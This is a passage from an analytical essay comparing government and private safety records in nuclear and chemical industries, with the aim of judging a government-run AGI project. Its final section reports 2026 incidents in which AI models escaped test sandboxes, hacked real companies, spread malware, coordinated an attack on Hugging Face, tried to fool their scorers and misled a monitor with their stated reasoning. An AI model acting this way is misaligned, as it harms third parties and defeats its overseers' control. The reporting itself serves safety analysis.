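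The Soviet navy had still more accidents. In July 1961 a coolant pipe failed on the submarine K-19, which had no backup cooling system for its reactor. Crew members went into the reactor compartment to build one from spare pipe, and eight of them died within about three weeks. A liquid-metal-cooled reactor failed on K-27 in 1968 and killed nine. In 1985 workers refueling K-431 near Vladivostok lifted the reactor's lid too far, which pulled up the control rods and caused an explosion that killed ten. Soviet officials had rushed K-19 into service to catch up with the United States, and the Soviet navy had no office with Rickover's power to refuse a reactor.

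Three fatal accidents are a small sample. If both navies had faced equal risks and run their reactors for similar lengths of time, chance alone would have put all three on the Soviet side one time in eight:

(½)³ = ⅛.

Adding the uncontrolled reactor startups on the Soviet submarines K-11 in 1965 and K-140 in 1968 brings this down to one in 32. The two navies' exposure is only roughly comparable, but the difference is probably real. State ownership, secrecy and urgency were common to both navies, so they can't explain the difference.

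Rickover's methods may be hard to copy, because he had steady funding, a technology with well-understood physics and more than thirty years in charge. A government-run AGI project could give one office the power to reject a system that its political superiors wanted, but the office would still need a way to tell which systems to reject.

### New safety rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to approve at least three experimental commercial reactors, with the goal of having them critical by July 4, 2026. The department had long regulated its own reactors, and it extended that power to private reactors, some of them outside its laboratories. Amazon, Google and Meta are among the backers of small reactors, which they hope will one day power AI, so AI is part of the commercial pressure behind the program.

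Brumfiel, reporting for NPR, obtained more than a dozen of the department's rewritten safety orders and found that officials had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. The new orders raise the radiation dose that triggers an official accident investigation. They also drop the requirement that each critical safety system have a named engineer, which was close to Rickover's idea of personal responsibility. Officials condensed seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, into a single 23-page directive. They also replaced a ban on most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers with a statement that such discharges "should be avoided."

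The orders also drop the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle, which requires operators to keep doses below the legal limit whenever they reasonably can. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told Brumfiel that many people in the industry find ALARA too burdensome and that it deserves another look. But she thought officials should have opened the changes to public discussion.

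The department had shared the new orders with the ten companies in the program but not with the public. It could do this because changes to its orders, unlike changes to federal regulations, do not require public comment. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that the department published the orders after the story came out and said they modernized the process while maintaining safety. The department had described the earlier copies as part of an "iterative effort," though the ones NPR saw were marked as approved.

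The Department of Energy had to publish its proposal to relax worker safety regulations for the same program, and it asked for comments in *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026). The NRC now wants to drop ALARA too, while leaving its dose limits unchanged, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). Dropping ALARA is therefore not unique to self-regulating agencies, but the NRC, unlike the department, published its plan first. Even the NRC's independence has limits, since Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in 2025.

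The program beat a deadline that skeptics had thought impossible. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that a fourth reactor had gone critical, eight months after its builder broke ground. This provides little evidence about the new rules, however, because the reactor was tested at zero power. It produced almost no heat, so the test did not show whether it could be cooled safely during an accident.

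### A Safety Board with one member

The rewritten orders apply to the experimental reactors, but an initiative called Project Velocity is also revising dozens of safety, construction and oversight requirements for the weapons plants to speed up work on warheads. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key* reports that the directors of the three weapons laboratories support it. Officials often wrote the old rules in response to particular incidents, and then found them politically hard to remove. That can leave pointless rules in place, but it also preserves what an organization learned from its accidents.

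Williams (2026), who heads the NNSA, told Congress in April that the agency would become an organization "focused on weapons production" and would deliver "at speed." The administration asked for $27.4 billion for weapons in fiscal 2027, up from $24.2 billion. According to figures in ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026), the Safety Board got $42 million for 2026, or about $1 for every $580 spent on weapons. The White House had requested $45 million for that year and did so again for 2027, so it was not trying to deprive the Board of money.

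The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum in January 2025, and Patricia Lee has been its only member since that October, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Her term ends in October 2027. The staff can still inspect plants, but without a quorum the Board can't take certain formal actions. Some Energy Department officials have also cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering the Board's requests.

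In a March 2026 memo, two senior department officials told field offices to refer upward any request from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that might exceed its powers. They argued that the Board only advises, that its staff had sometimes overreached, and that the department must protect confidential deliberations. They also barred field offices from sharing drafts of new safety rules. The Board attached the memo to a letter of complaint in April (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

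The department is right that the Board cannot give orders, but its claim to decide what the Board may see is weaker. The law requires the secretary to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary, with narrow exceptions for people who lack a clearance or have no need for the information. When the department tried similar restrictions in 2018, Congress tightened the law, and GAO later found that the department had wrongly claimed the right to judge what access was appropriate.

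In January 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported delays in getting access from the Department of Energy, but no formal refusals. By July, it told Congress that the department had refused it access eight times in six months and that its access problems were the worst in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). The department had withheld the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules for two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. It had also stopped cooperating with a review of the electrical testers used on warheads there, which could send stray current into a weapon if they malfunctioned. The Board had still not received an annual report on criticality safety that was due in January.

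The department had finished an internal study of pit production, but the Board was still waiting for it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued for the study in August (Horwath, 2026, *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study*). In late November the Board still lacked full access to the government's nuclear site in Nevada, according to *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026).

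The department's own supervision has also weakened. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) noted in another letter that the department sent home most of the NNSA's federal staff during a government shutdown that began in October 2025, while contractors continued nuclear work. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* that GAO found staff losses had also reduced federal oversight of nuclear material security.

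No major accident has followed these changes, and it is too early to say whether they have made one more likely. But the June 2026 glovebox fire at Los Alamos was the fourth preventable one there since 2023. More than half a century after the second big fire at Rocky Flats, most gloveboxes in the Los Alamos plutonium building still lack the automatic fire suppression that the rules require, according to Horwath (2026), *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*.

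State governments still have some power that the department cannot ignore. Scripps News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab pose* (2026) reports that in December 2026 New Mexico moved to revoke the permit for the country's only underground nuclear waste repository because federal officials had failed to deal with 2,600 deteriorating drums of radioactive waste at Los Alamos. Losing the repository would disrupt cleanup across the weapons complex, so the threat gives New Mexico leverage that the Safety Board has never had.

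## Accident records of private hazardous industries

Accidents in state programs are evidence against government control only if private operators did better with similar hazards. The closest comparison is enriched uranium processing, because two of the 22 process accidents happened at commercial plants, Wood River Junction in 1964 and Tokaimura in 1999. Government regulators oversaw both plants but had given them very little attention.

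### Wood River Junction

Neither Robert Peabody, the operator who died at Wood River Junction, nor the other eight operators had worked with nuclear material before joining the plant. Bills, Doan and colleagues (1964) found in *Report of the AEC Technical Review Committee* that most of them had little experience of chemical work either. The company's nuclear safety manager, who worked in Missouri, visited twice in January 1964, before the plant started handling enriched uranium, and apparently did not return before the accident in July.

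The plant produced more contaminated solvent than its designers had expected, and nobody had written a procedure for cleaning it. Operators poured it into an 11-liter bottle with a cleaning solution and mixed the two by rocking the bottle across their shoulders. In mid-July one of them suggested using a large tank with a stirrer instead. Two shift supervisors agreed, as long as the solvent contained very little uranium. The plant superintendent apparently never heard about the change, and neither did the third supervisor, who had designed safe equipment for the same job. That equipment was at the plant, but nobody had installed it.

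Peabody mistook a bottle of concentrated uranium for solvent, although the bottle was correctly labeled and stood on a cart behind ropes. The committee could not explain the mistake.

The Atomic Energy Commission had licensed the plant, but McLaughlin and colleagues note that its inspectors had not visited in the 131 days since startup. The Commission appointed the investigating committee, which finished its report within 15 weeks. The report criticizes the company for failing to audit the plant but does not mention the Commission's failure to inspect it. Inspectors later visited, and in 1965 they found that the company could not account for about 6 kilograms of uranium-235, more than twice the amount in Peabody's bottle. A memo from the Commission's licensing staff, *Unaccounted for U-235 at United Nuclear Corporation's Wood River Junction Plant* (Nussbaumer, 1965), called this a cause for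 concern because of the criticality risk.

### Tokaimura

JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, processed uranium for reactor fuel at Tokaimura, northeast of Tokyo. Most of its uranium was enriched to 5 percent or less, but it occasionally made small amounts at nearly 19 percent for Joyo, a state institute's experimental reactor. The license for this work required operators to dissolve no more than 2.4 kilograms of uranium at a time in a special vessel and then collect the solution in narrow columns.

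Operators could save about an hour by dissolving the powder in steel buckets, and JCO wrote this shortcut into its procedure. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Review of the Tokai-mura Criticality Accident* (2000), the company's manufacturing and quality divisions approved the procedure without a review by its safety division. Company spokesmen later said the company had not shown it to the regulator because they knew the regulator would reject it. Arthur Compton had given much the same reason for not asking the University of Chicago's president about the first reactor.

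In September 1999 the workers took a further shortcut by pouring the solution into a wide tank with a stirrer instead of the columns. The tap under the columns was only 10 centimeters above the floor, which made it awkward to fill containers. Two of the three workers had never done this job before, and the third had a few months' experience. JCO had last made fuel for Joyo about three years earlier. Foreign competition had since cut its profits, and it had laid off about a third of its staff within the past year. On September 30 the workers had almost finished pouring in the last of the order's seven batches when the tank went critical.

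The chain reaction continued for nearly twenty hours, partly because water in a cooling jacket reflected neutrons back into the tank. Teams of workers drained the water in short shifts. Two of the three men who had been doing the job when the reaction started died, one after 82 days and the other after 210.

The 1999 criticality accident at JCO's uranium plant in Tokaimura, Japan, was the first process accident to give members of the public measurable doses. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent three experts two weeks later, and its *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission* (1999) records that officials evacuated 161 people living within about 350 meters and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors for about 18 hours. None of the evacuated residents received more than 2.5 rem, but the town's mayor did not recommend leaving until four and a half hours after the accident began.

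The regulator was partly responsible for the slow response. It had concluded in its licensing review that a criticality accident at the plant was impossible, so the plant had no criticality alarm and the national plan for nuclear disasters did not cover it. The regulator had stopped inspecting the plant's operations in 1992 to focus on other priorities, though it checked a storage room in 1995. After a fire and explosion at a nearby nuclear site in 1997, it decided that JCO still did not need inspecting because the company had reported no incidents. IAEA experts found that the law apparently did not require regular inspections of such plants.

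The Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed with the Japanese government that poor oversight, a weak safety culture and inadequate training had caused the accident. It decided that its own oversight program needed no changes. The commission had an interest in reaching that conclusion, although American rules did require criticality alarms and its inspectors did visit regularly.

Regulators can be just as inattentive to state plants. When the Novosibirsk plant in Russia had its accident in 1997, the authorities did not know that its criticality limits had changed 13 years earlier. JCO did face consequences for its accident, however. The government revoked its license, a court convicted six of its managers and employees in 2003, and early news reports estimated its compensation bill at $93 million or more.

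### Why two accidents do not give a rate

To compare rates, suppose that private plants, which had two of the 22 accidents and three of the nine deaths, did a share *s* of all the work. Their accident rate, divided by the rate at state plants, is then

(2/*s*) / (20/(1 − *s*)).

Private and state plants had equal accident rates per ton if the private share of the work, *s*, was one eleventh, or about 9 percent. Private plants had the lower rate if their share was larger than that. For deaths, the rates are equal at a private share of one third. With a private share of 20 percent, for example, private plants would have had fewer accidents per ton than state plants but more deaths per ton.

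Without tonnages, the real private share is unknown, and even an exact figure might not show whether private or state plants were safer, because only two of the 22 accidents were private. If the two kinds of plant were equally safe, chance could easily produce that count for any private share between about 1 and 29 percent.

Both private accidents were fatal, compared with four of the 20 at state plants. If the six fatal accidents had fallen at random among the 22, the chance that both private ones would be among them is

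(6/22) × (5/21) ≈ 6.5 percent.

This is weak evidence that private accidents were more dangerous, and working methods may explain it better than ownership. The American Nuclear Society notes that everyone who died in a process accident was within about a meter of it. At Wood River and Tokaimura, workers were pouring solution into a tank by hand, while several accidents at state plants happened behind thick shielding or with nobody nearby.

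### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Power reactors are another point of comparison, because both companies and governments have run them for decades. Private utilities ran the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl. The table also includes the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, because its gas leak was the deadliest accident in the chemical industry's history.

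| Accident | Operator | Early deaths from radiation or gas | Warning to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Private utility | None | News the same morning; advice to some residents to leave after two days |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Private chemical company | More than 2,000 by the first official count | No effective warning |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Soviet state | About 30 | Evacuation of the nearest town after about 36 hours |
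| Fukushima Daiichi, 2011 | Private utility | None | Evacuation order the same evening |

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* traces Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to events inside the plant that human error made worse, and Fukushima to an earthquake and tsunami. In all three cases, someone already knew of the danger, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it, or they did not act on it.

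At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated that it had closed. Operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Much the same thing had happened in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but that reactor was at low power and escaped serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

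At Chernobyl, operators were running a safety test at low power, where that type of reactor was unstable. The reactor's control rods could also briefly speed up the chain reaction as they entered the core. A 1975 accident at a reactor near Leningrad had revealed some of these dangers, but Soviet officials never properly explained them to the operators of similar plants. The Soviet government announced the accident nearly three days after the explosion, and only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

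In 2008 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 meters. The plant's defenses were designed for less than 6 meters, but TEPCO asked for further study and left them unchanged. In March 2011 a wave about 14 meters high flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. An inquiry for Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. More than 2,000 people from the region later died from the strain of evacuation and displacement.

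A company could evidently fail to pass on a safety warning even without official secrecy, and Soviet secrecy blocked such warnings on a larger scale. The American and Soviet responses to accidents differed more clearly. A presidential commission published a critical report on Three Mile Island about seven months after the accident. American utilities set up their own inspection body the same year, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and chose the first captain of the submarine *Nautilus* to run it. The Soviet government gave foreign experts a detailed account of Chernobyl within four months, but blamed the operators and played down the design faults.

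Chernobyl was one reactor in one state program, and France's state-controlled utility has run dozens of power reactors since the 1970s without an accident on that scale. Three Mile Island was much less harmful than Chernobyl largely because it had a strong containment building, which American regulators required and the Soviet reactor lacked.

### Bhopal

By the early 1980s the Bhopal plant was losing money, and its managers were cutting staff, training and maintenance. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant. Union Carbide was also the contractor at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge from 1947 to 1984, a period that included the 1958 criticality accident and the mercury losses there.

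On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank that held about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides. The reaction built up heat and pressure, and a cloud of gas drifted over the crowded neighborhoods next to the plant. A refrigeration system might have slowed the reaction, but managers had shut it off months earlier to save money. The flare tower, which should have burned off escaping gas, was out of service for repairs, and the scrubber meant to neutralize the gas was too small for such a leak.

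Secrecy made the Bhopal gas leak deadlier. Neighbors didn't know what the plant stored or that a wet cloth over the face might help. The public siren sounded only briefly at first, because the company usually avoided alarming the neighborhood over leaks. Doctors treated thousands of people without reliable information from the company about the gas. A team of the company's American engineers had warned in 1982 that a serious toxic release was possible, but residents never saw its report.

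The Indian authorities recognized more than 5,000 deaths from the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant, and other estimates are several times higher. Union Carbide has argued that a disgruntled worker caused the leak by deliberately putting water in a storage tank. Many investigators reject this, and sabotage would not explain why several safety systems were unavailable. In 1989 the company settled with the Indian government for $470 million, or less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people whose claims the authorities later accepted.

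Cost pressure weakened safety at Bhopal, as production deadlines had at Mayak. The company withheld information without any military reason for secrecy, and the state did little to make it disclose more. Indian officials had licensed the plant and let people settle beside it, and government-controlled investors owned part of the local firm.

### Studies of public and private owners

Comparing many similar plants under one law avoids some of the problems of comparing famous disasters. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, did this for two American environmental laws. They expected public agencies to break the law more often, for reasons that have little to do with how careful their managers are. A company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to customers, but a city's water department may need politicians to approve higher charges. Fines also deter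 an agency less because the public pays them, and a regulator can rarely shut an agency down. Their example is the US Navy, which the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put out of business.

An agency can also ask politicians for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of court cases over its Tellico Dam and then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam from the laws blocking it.

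The study covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011. It also covered 4,277 larger water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for features such as the size of a facility, its past violations, its state and the incomes of people living nearby:

| Measure | Average facility | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
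|---|---|---|
| Breaking Clean Air Act rules in a given year | About 11% | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent Clean Air Act violations in a given year | About 5% | 20% more likely |
| Drinking water health violations per year | 0.15 | 14% more |
| Drinking water monitoring and reporting violations per year | 0.69 | 29% more |

Monitoring and reporting violations are probably the best test of management, because health violations also depend on how clean a utility's water source is. All four differences were statistically significant, but most were small in absolute terms. A public power plant or hospital was only about one percentage point more likely than a private one to be breaking the Clean Air Act in a given year.

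The evidence on punishment was weaker. Regulators were about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital for breaking air pollution rules than a private one. They were also slightly less likely to impose any sanction on public plants and hospitals, or to take formal action against public water utilities, but neither difference was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still treat the water utility result as support for their argument because their data covered nearly every facility. But even with complete data, the difference could be due to chance, since a few cases could have gone the other way.

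Konisky and Teodoro's result on violations was no longer statistically significant when they included every type of large air polluter. A 2008 study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec reported little difference between public and private owners, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results are broadly consistent with theirs. Cities and other local bodies owned most of the public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's study, and only about 4 percent of the public power plants were federal, so the results are only indirect evidence about a national weapons program.

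Earnhart and Jacobson, in *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, studied how public and private facilities respond to enforcement of water pollution rules. Their results suggest that forces outside managers' control contribute to violations at publicly owned sewage plants. This fits the argument about political budgets and makes it less likely that public managers simply care less. They also think that motives other than money may lead managers to respond more strongly to regulators. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) points out that governments could give public plants stronger incentives and more help to comply, as an alternative to selling them.

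Research on reactor sales is closer to the nuclear question. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change at those they kept:

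effect of sale = (sold after − sold before) − (kept after − kept before).

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes nationwide trends that affected both groups. After the sales, the reactors that changed hands had fewer fires, fewer unplanned events that could lead to an accident, fewer serious enforcement actions and lower radiation doses to workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. But the reactors were producing more electricity than before, which should have given them more opportunities for incidents.

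Hausman thinks the new owners maintained their plants better because they lost sales during a shutdown, whereas the old utilities could recover many of their costs through regulated prices. She cautions that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that it might not hold for a plant about to shut for good. Most of the sellers were private companies too, so her study tests market incentives more than private ownership. The events she counted were much less serious than meltdowns, which are too rare to measure this way.

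### Obstacles to a fair comparison

No single measure of exposure covers plutonium plants, power reactors and pesticide factories. Comparisons also need to account for when each accident happened. The Wood River accident happened when accidents at state plants were also common, but the accident at JCO's plant in Tokaimura happened about thirty years after Mayak had replaced most of its wide vessels. JCO's record therefore looks worse than its single accident suggests, because it had decades of other operators' mistakes to learn from.

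Governments and companies have both hidden safety records, which distorts the comparison between them in both directions. Soviet secrecy long made the state's record look better than it was. In 1975 the Banqiao Dam in China failed and killed tens of thousands of people, more than Bhopal by most counts. The Chinese government kept the official toll secret for thirty years. The private utility TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records at its reactors for years.

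The effect of ownership on safety is also hard to separate from the effect of the law. Private plants had regulators who could revoke their licenses and neighbors who could sue, while most state weapons plants regulated themselves. Governments therefore deserve some of the credit for good private records. Weapons plants operated by contractors were neither fully private nor fully state-run.

Private ownership did not prevent the kind of mistake that killed people at Mayak. Workers at the private plants at Wood River and Tokaimura also used the wrong vessel to save time and effort. When the same regulator oversees both state and private facilities, the private ones seem to follow its rules somewhat better, but the difference is too small to explain the gap between a good nuclear program and a disastrous one. An independent regulator is of little use unless it visits the plant, and regulators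 visited Wood River and Tokaimura too rarely.

Hausman's evidence that profit can encourage safety applies best to accidents whose damage a company can pay for. Japanese law put no cap on TEPCO's liability, but a company cannot lose more than it owns. By 2016 the government's estimate of the cost of the Fukushima disaster was 21.5 trillion yen, roughly six times TEPCO's stock market value just before the accident. A purely profit-minded owner would therefore have counted only about a sixth of the potential damage when deciding how much to spend on a higher seawall. The Japanese government took control of TEPCO in 2012, and the public has paid much of the cost since. An AI company would have the same weak incentive to spend on safety if its system could do more harm than the company could pay for.

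## How AI companies have handled their accidents

A government-run AGI project would replace or absorb private AI developers, so their safety record is the relevant comparison. Much of the public evidence comes from 2026, when AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking ability.

### The 2026 testing incidents

In a typical hacking test, a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model should work inside a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from outside systems. The security firm Irregular provided such tests to Anthropic, Google and Meta, but setup errors left some of the sandboxes connected to the internet.

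Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four incidents involving four versions of its Claude model. The prompts told the models they had no internet access. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. Another uploaded malware to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it in about an hour.

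Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without retrieving any information, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model breached one company and changed its internal systems.

OpenAI's models escaped their sandboxes by finding and using unknown flaws in the surrounding software, although nobody had left a connection open. They were working as agents, carrying out long tasks without supervision, and each was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.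 Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

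### Small harms and an unknown rate

The company incidents caused no reported injuries, and their known damage is minor compared with that of the nuclear accidents. It consists of stolen credentials, exposed or deleted data, and cleanup work. OpenAI's agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test material into a public dataset, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

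The incidents look more worrying when viewed as near misses, because the companies' own safeguards did little to stop them. Hugging Face's security team halted the attack on its systems, and the public software library automatically removed the malicious package. One Claude model stopped on its own when it recognized that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that episode from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance.

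Anthropic is the only one of the four companies for which even a rough accident rate is possible. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

6 / 141,006 ≈ 1 in 23,500.

That search missed a group of transcripts containing a seventh run, the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which gives

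7 / 481,000,000 ≈ 1 in 69 million.

The two rates differ about 3,000-fold because the larger search included much ordinary training and testing. The first rate is the better guide to hacking tests, but neither predicts how often a model would cause harm in normal use, where other safeguards apply.

Another problem is that OpenAI's agents influenced one another. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in, so it makes little sense to count them as hundreds of separate accidents. The Irregular incidents were not fully independent either. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an Irregular spokesperson said Meta's incident involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's.

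METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count can't show whether one developer is safer than another, because it isn't adjusted for how much each developer's agents are used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and health care have formal systems for recording accidents and near misses. Reports of AI incidents rely mostly on public information, which usually leaves out the model's written reasoning.

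### Disclosure in weeks or months

The companies acknowledged their incidents much faster than the nuclear states acknowledged contamination at Mayak and Hanford:

| Company | Incident | Company's acknowledgment | Disclosure delay | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 10–13 | July 21 | About 10 days | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 |
| Anthropic, first three | April onward | July 30 | Up to about 4 months | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records |
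| Anthropic, fourth | January | September | About 8 months | Anthropic was gathering records for METR |
| Google | May | Mid-September | About 4 months | The Wall Street Journal reported the incidents |
| Meta | Date not given | August 5 | Unknown | The Information reported the incident |

Anthropic's record is the best evidence for voluntary disclosure. It began searching for incidents on July 23, found three by the next day and published them six days later. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so it could probably have kept quiet for much longer.

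Anthropic also corrected itself in public. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to think the real systems were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, only about six weeks later, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. It concluded that the models had explained away signs that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. Its first account had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and its desire to publish quickly had limited the early analysis.

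OpenAI's first account was less complete. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the activity on its own network. According to its August timeline, the crucial alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. OpenAI also disclosed in August that one of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what that activity meant.

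Google and Meta confirmed their incidents only after journalists had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. The accusation may be unfair if Google also learned late, since Anthropic says Irregular did not know about the fault in Anthropic's tests until July. Meta confirmed its incident on the day it announced a coding product and would not give further details, according to WUWM (2026). *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts.

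The comparison with the nuclear states also favors the companies because their accidents are recent. An accident from 2026 can't yet have a disclosure delay of 30 years, and the table omits any accident that a company is still hiding. A similar comparison made in 1958 would have included the Windscale fire, which Britain acknowledged within days, but not the Green Run or an official account of the Mayak explosion. The companies also had relatively little harm to admit. Their conduct in 2026 is encouraging, but it does not show that they would be as open about an accident that could bankrupt them or send their managers to prison.

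### Who investigated

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack on Hugging Face. They reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice when gaps in the data became clear. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis.

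The reviewers had much more access than outsiders had to a Soviet plant, but OpenAI set the dates and agreed the seven questions with them. The agreed scope excluded the signs in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own network, and the quality of its safeguards and repairs. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the report, although the reviewers said that, apart from the removals they noted, it had taken out nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model involved, and they had to rely on another OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts. Agents using that second model had taken part in the attack.

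Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It lets employees share confidential information and gives METR eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. Both arrangements depend on the company's consent, whereas a presidential commission investigated Three Mile Island. But Hugging Face also investigated the attack on its own systems, so OpenAI, unlike the Soviet state at Mayak, did not control all the evidence.

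### Haste, repairs and recurrence

OpenAI's incident recurred after an incomplete repair. On July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service that the agents were using as a message board. The security team blocked one route to greater access and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had built another board. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. OpenAI had resumed testing about as quickly as the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge restarted after its 1958 criticality accident.

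Anthropic had a problem much like that of the nuclear plants around 1960, when production grew faster than attention to safety. By the spring of 2026, it was creating training environments, automated exercises in which models practice tasks and earn rewards, faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of them. To see what such faults could do, it trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model became willing to attack outside systems to complete its tasks. Haste therefore plausibly contributed to the real incidents, but Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

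Competition is an obvious source of this haste. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta fixed a serious flaw in its Muse agent immediately before releasing it. The flaw could have exposed sensitive internal databases. Anthropic says the world would benefit if the industry adopted a verifiable way of pacing development together, which suggests it sees limits to what one company can do by slowing down alone.

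The companies did accept some substantial delays. Anthropic paused tests and some training, and earlier in the year it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Both companies now use more automated monitoring to catch dangerous behavior during tests. OpenAI staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic asks its testing partners to check that a sandbox is sealed and that the tasks in it can be solved.

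A few months without another such intrusion would not be enough to show that these repairs work. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the original incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. Sealing the sandbox therefore matters as much as improving the model, because it can prevent harm even when the model misbehaves, as narrow vessels protected plutonium workers even when someone made a mistake.

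Meta employees later worried that Muse might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). This was a different kind of failure, so it doesn't count as a recurrence, but the public again learned of it from the press, which this time drew on internal staff posts.

### Outside checks in December 2026

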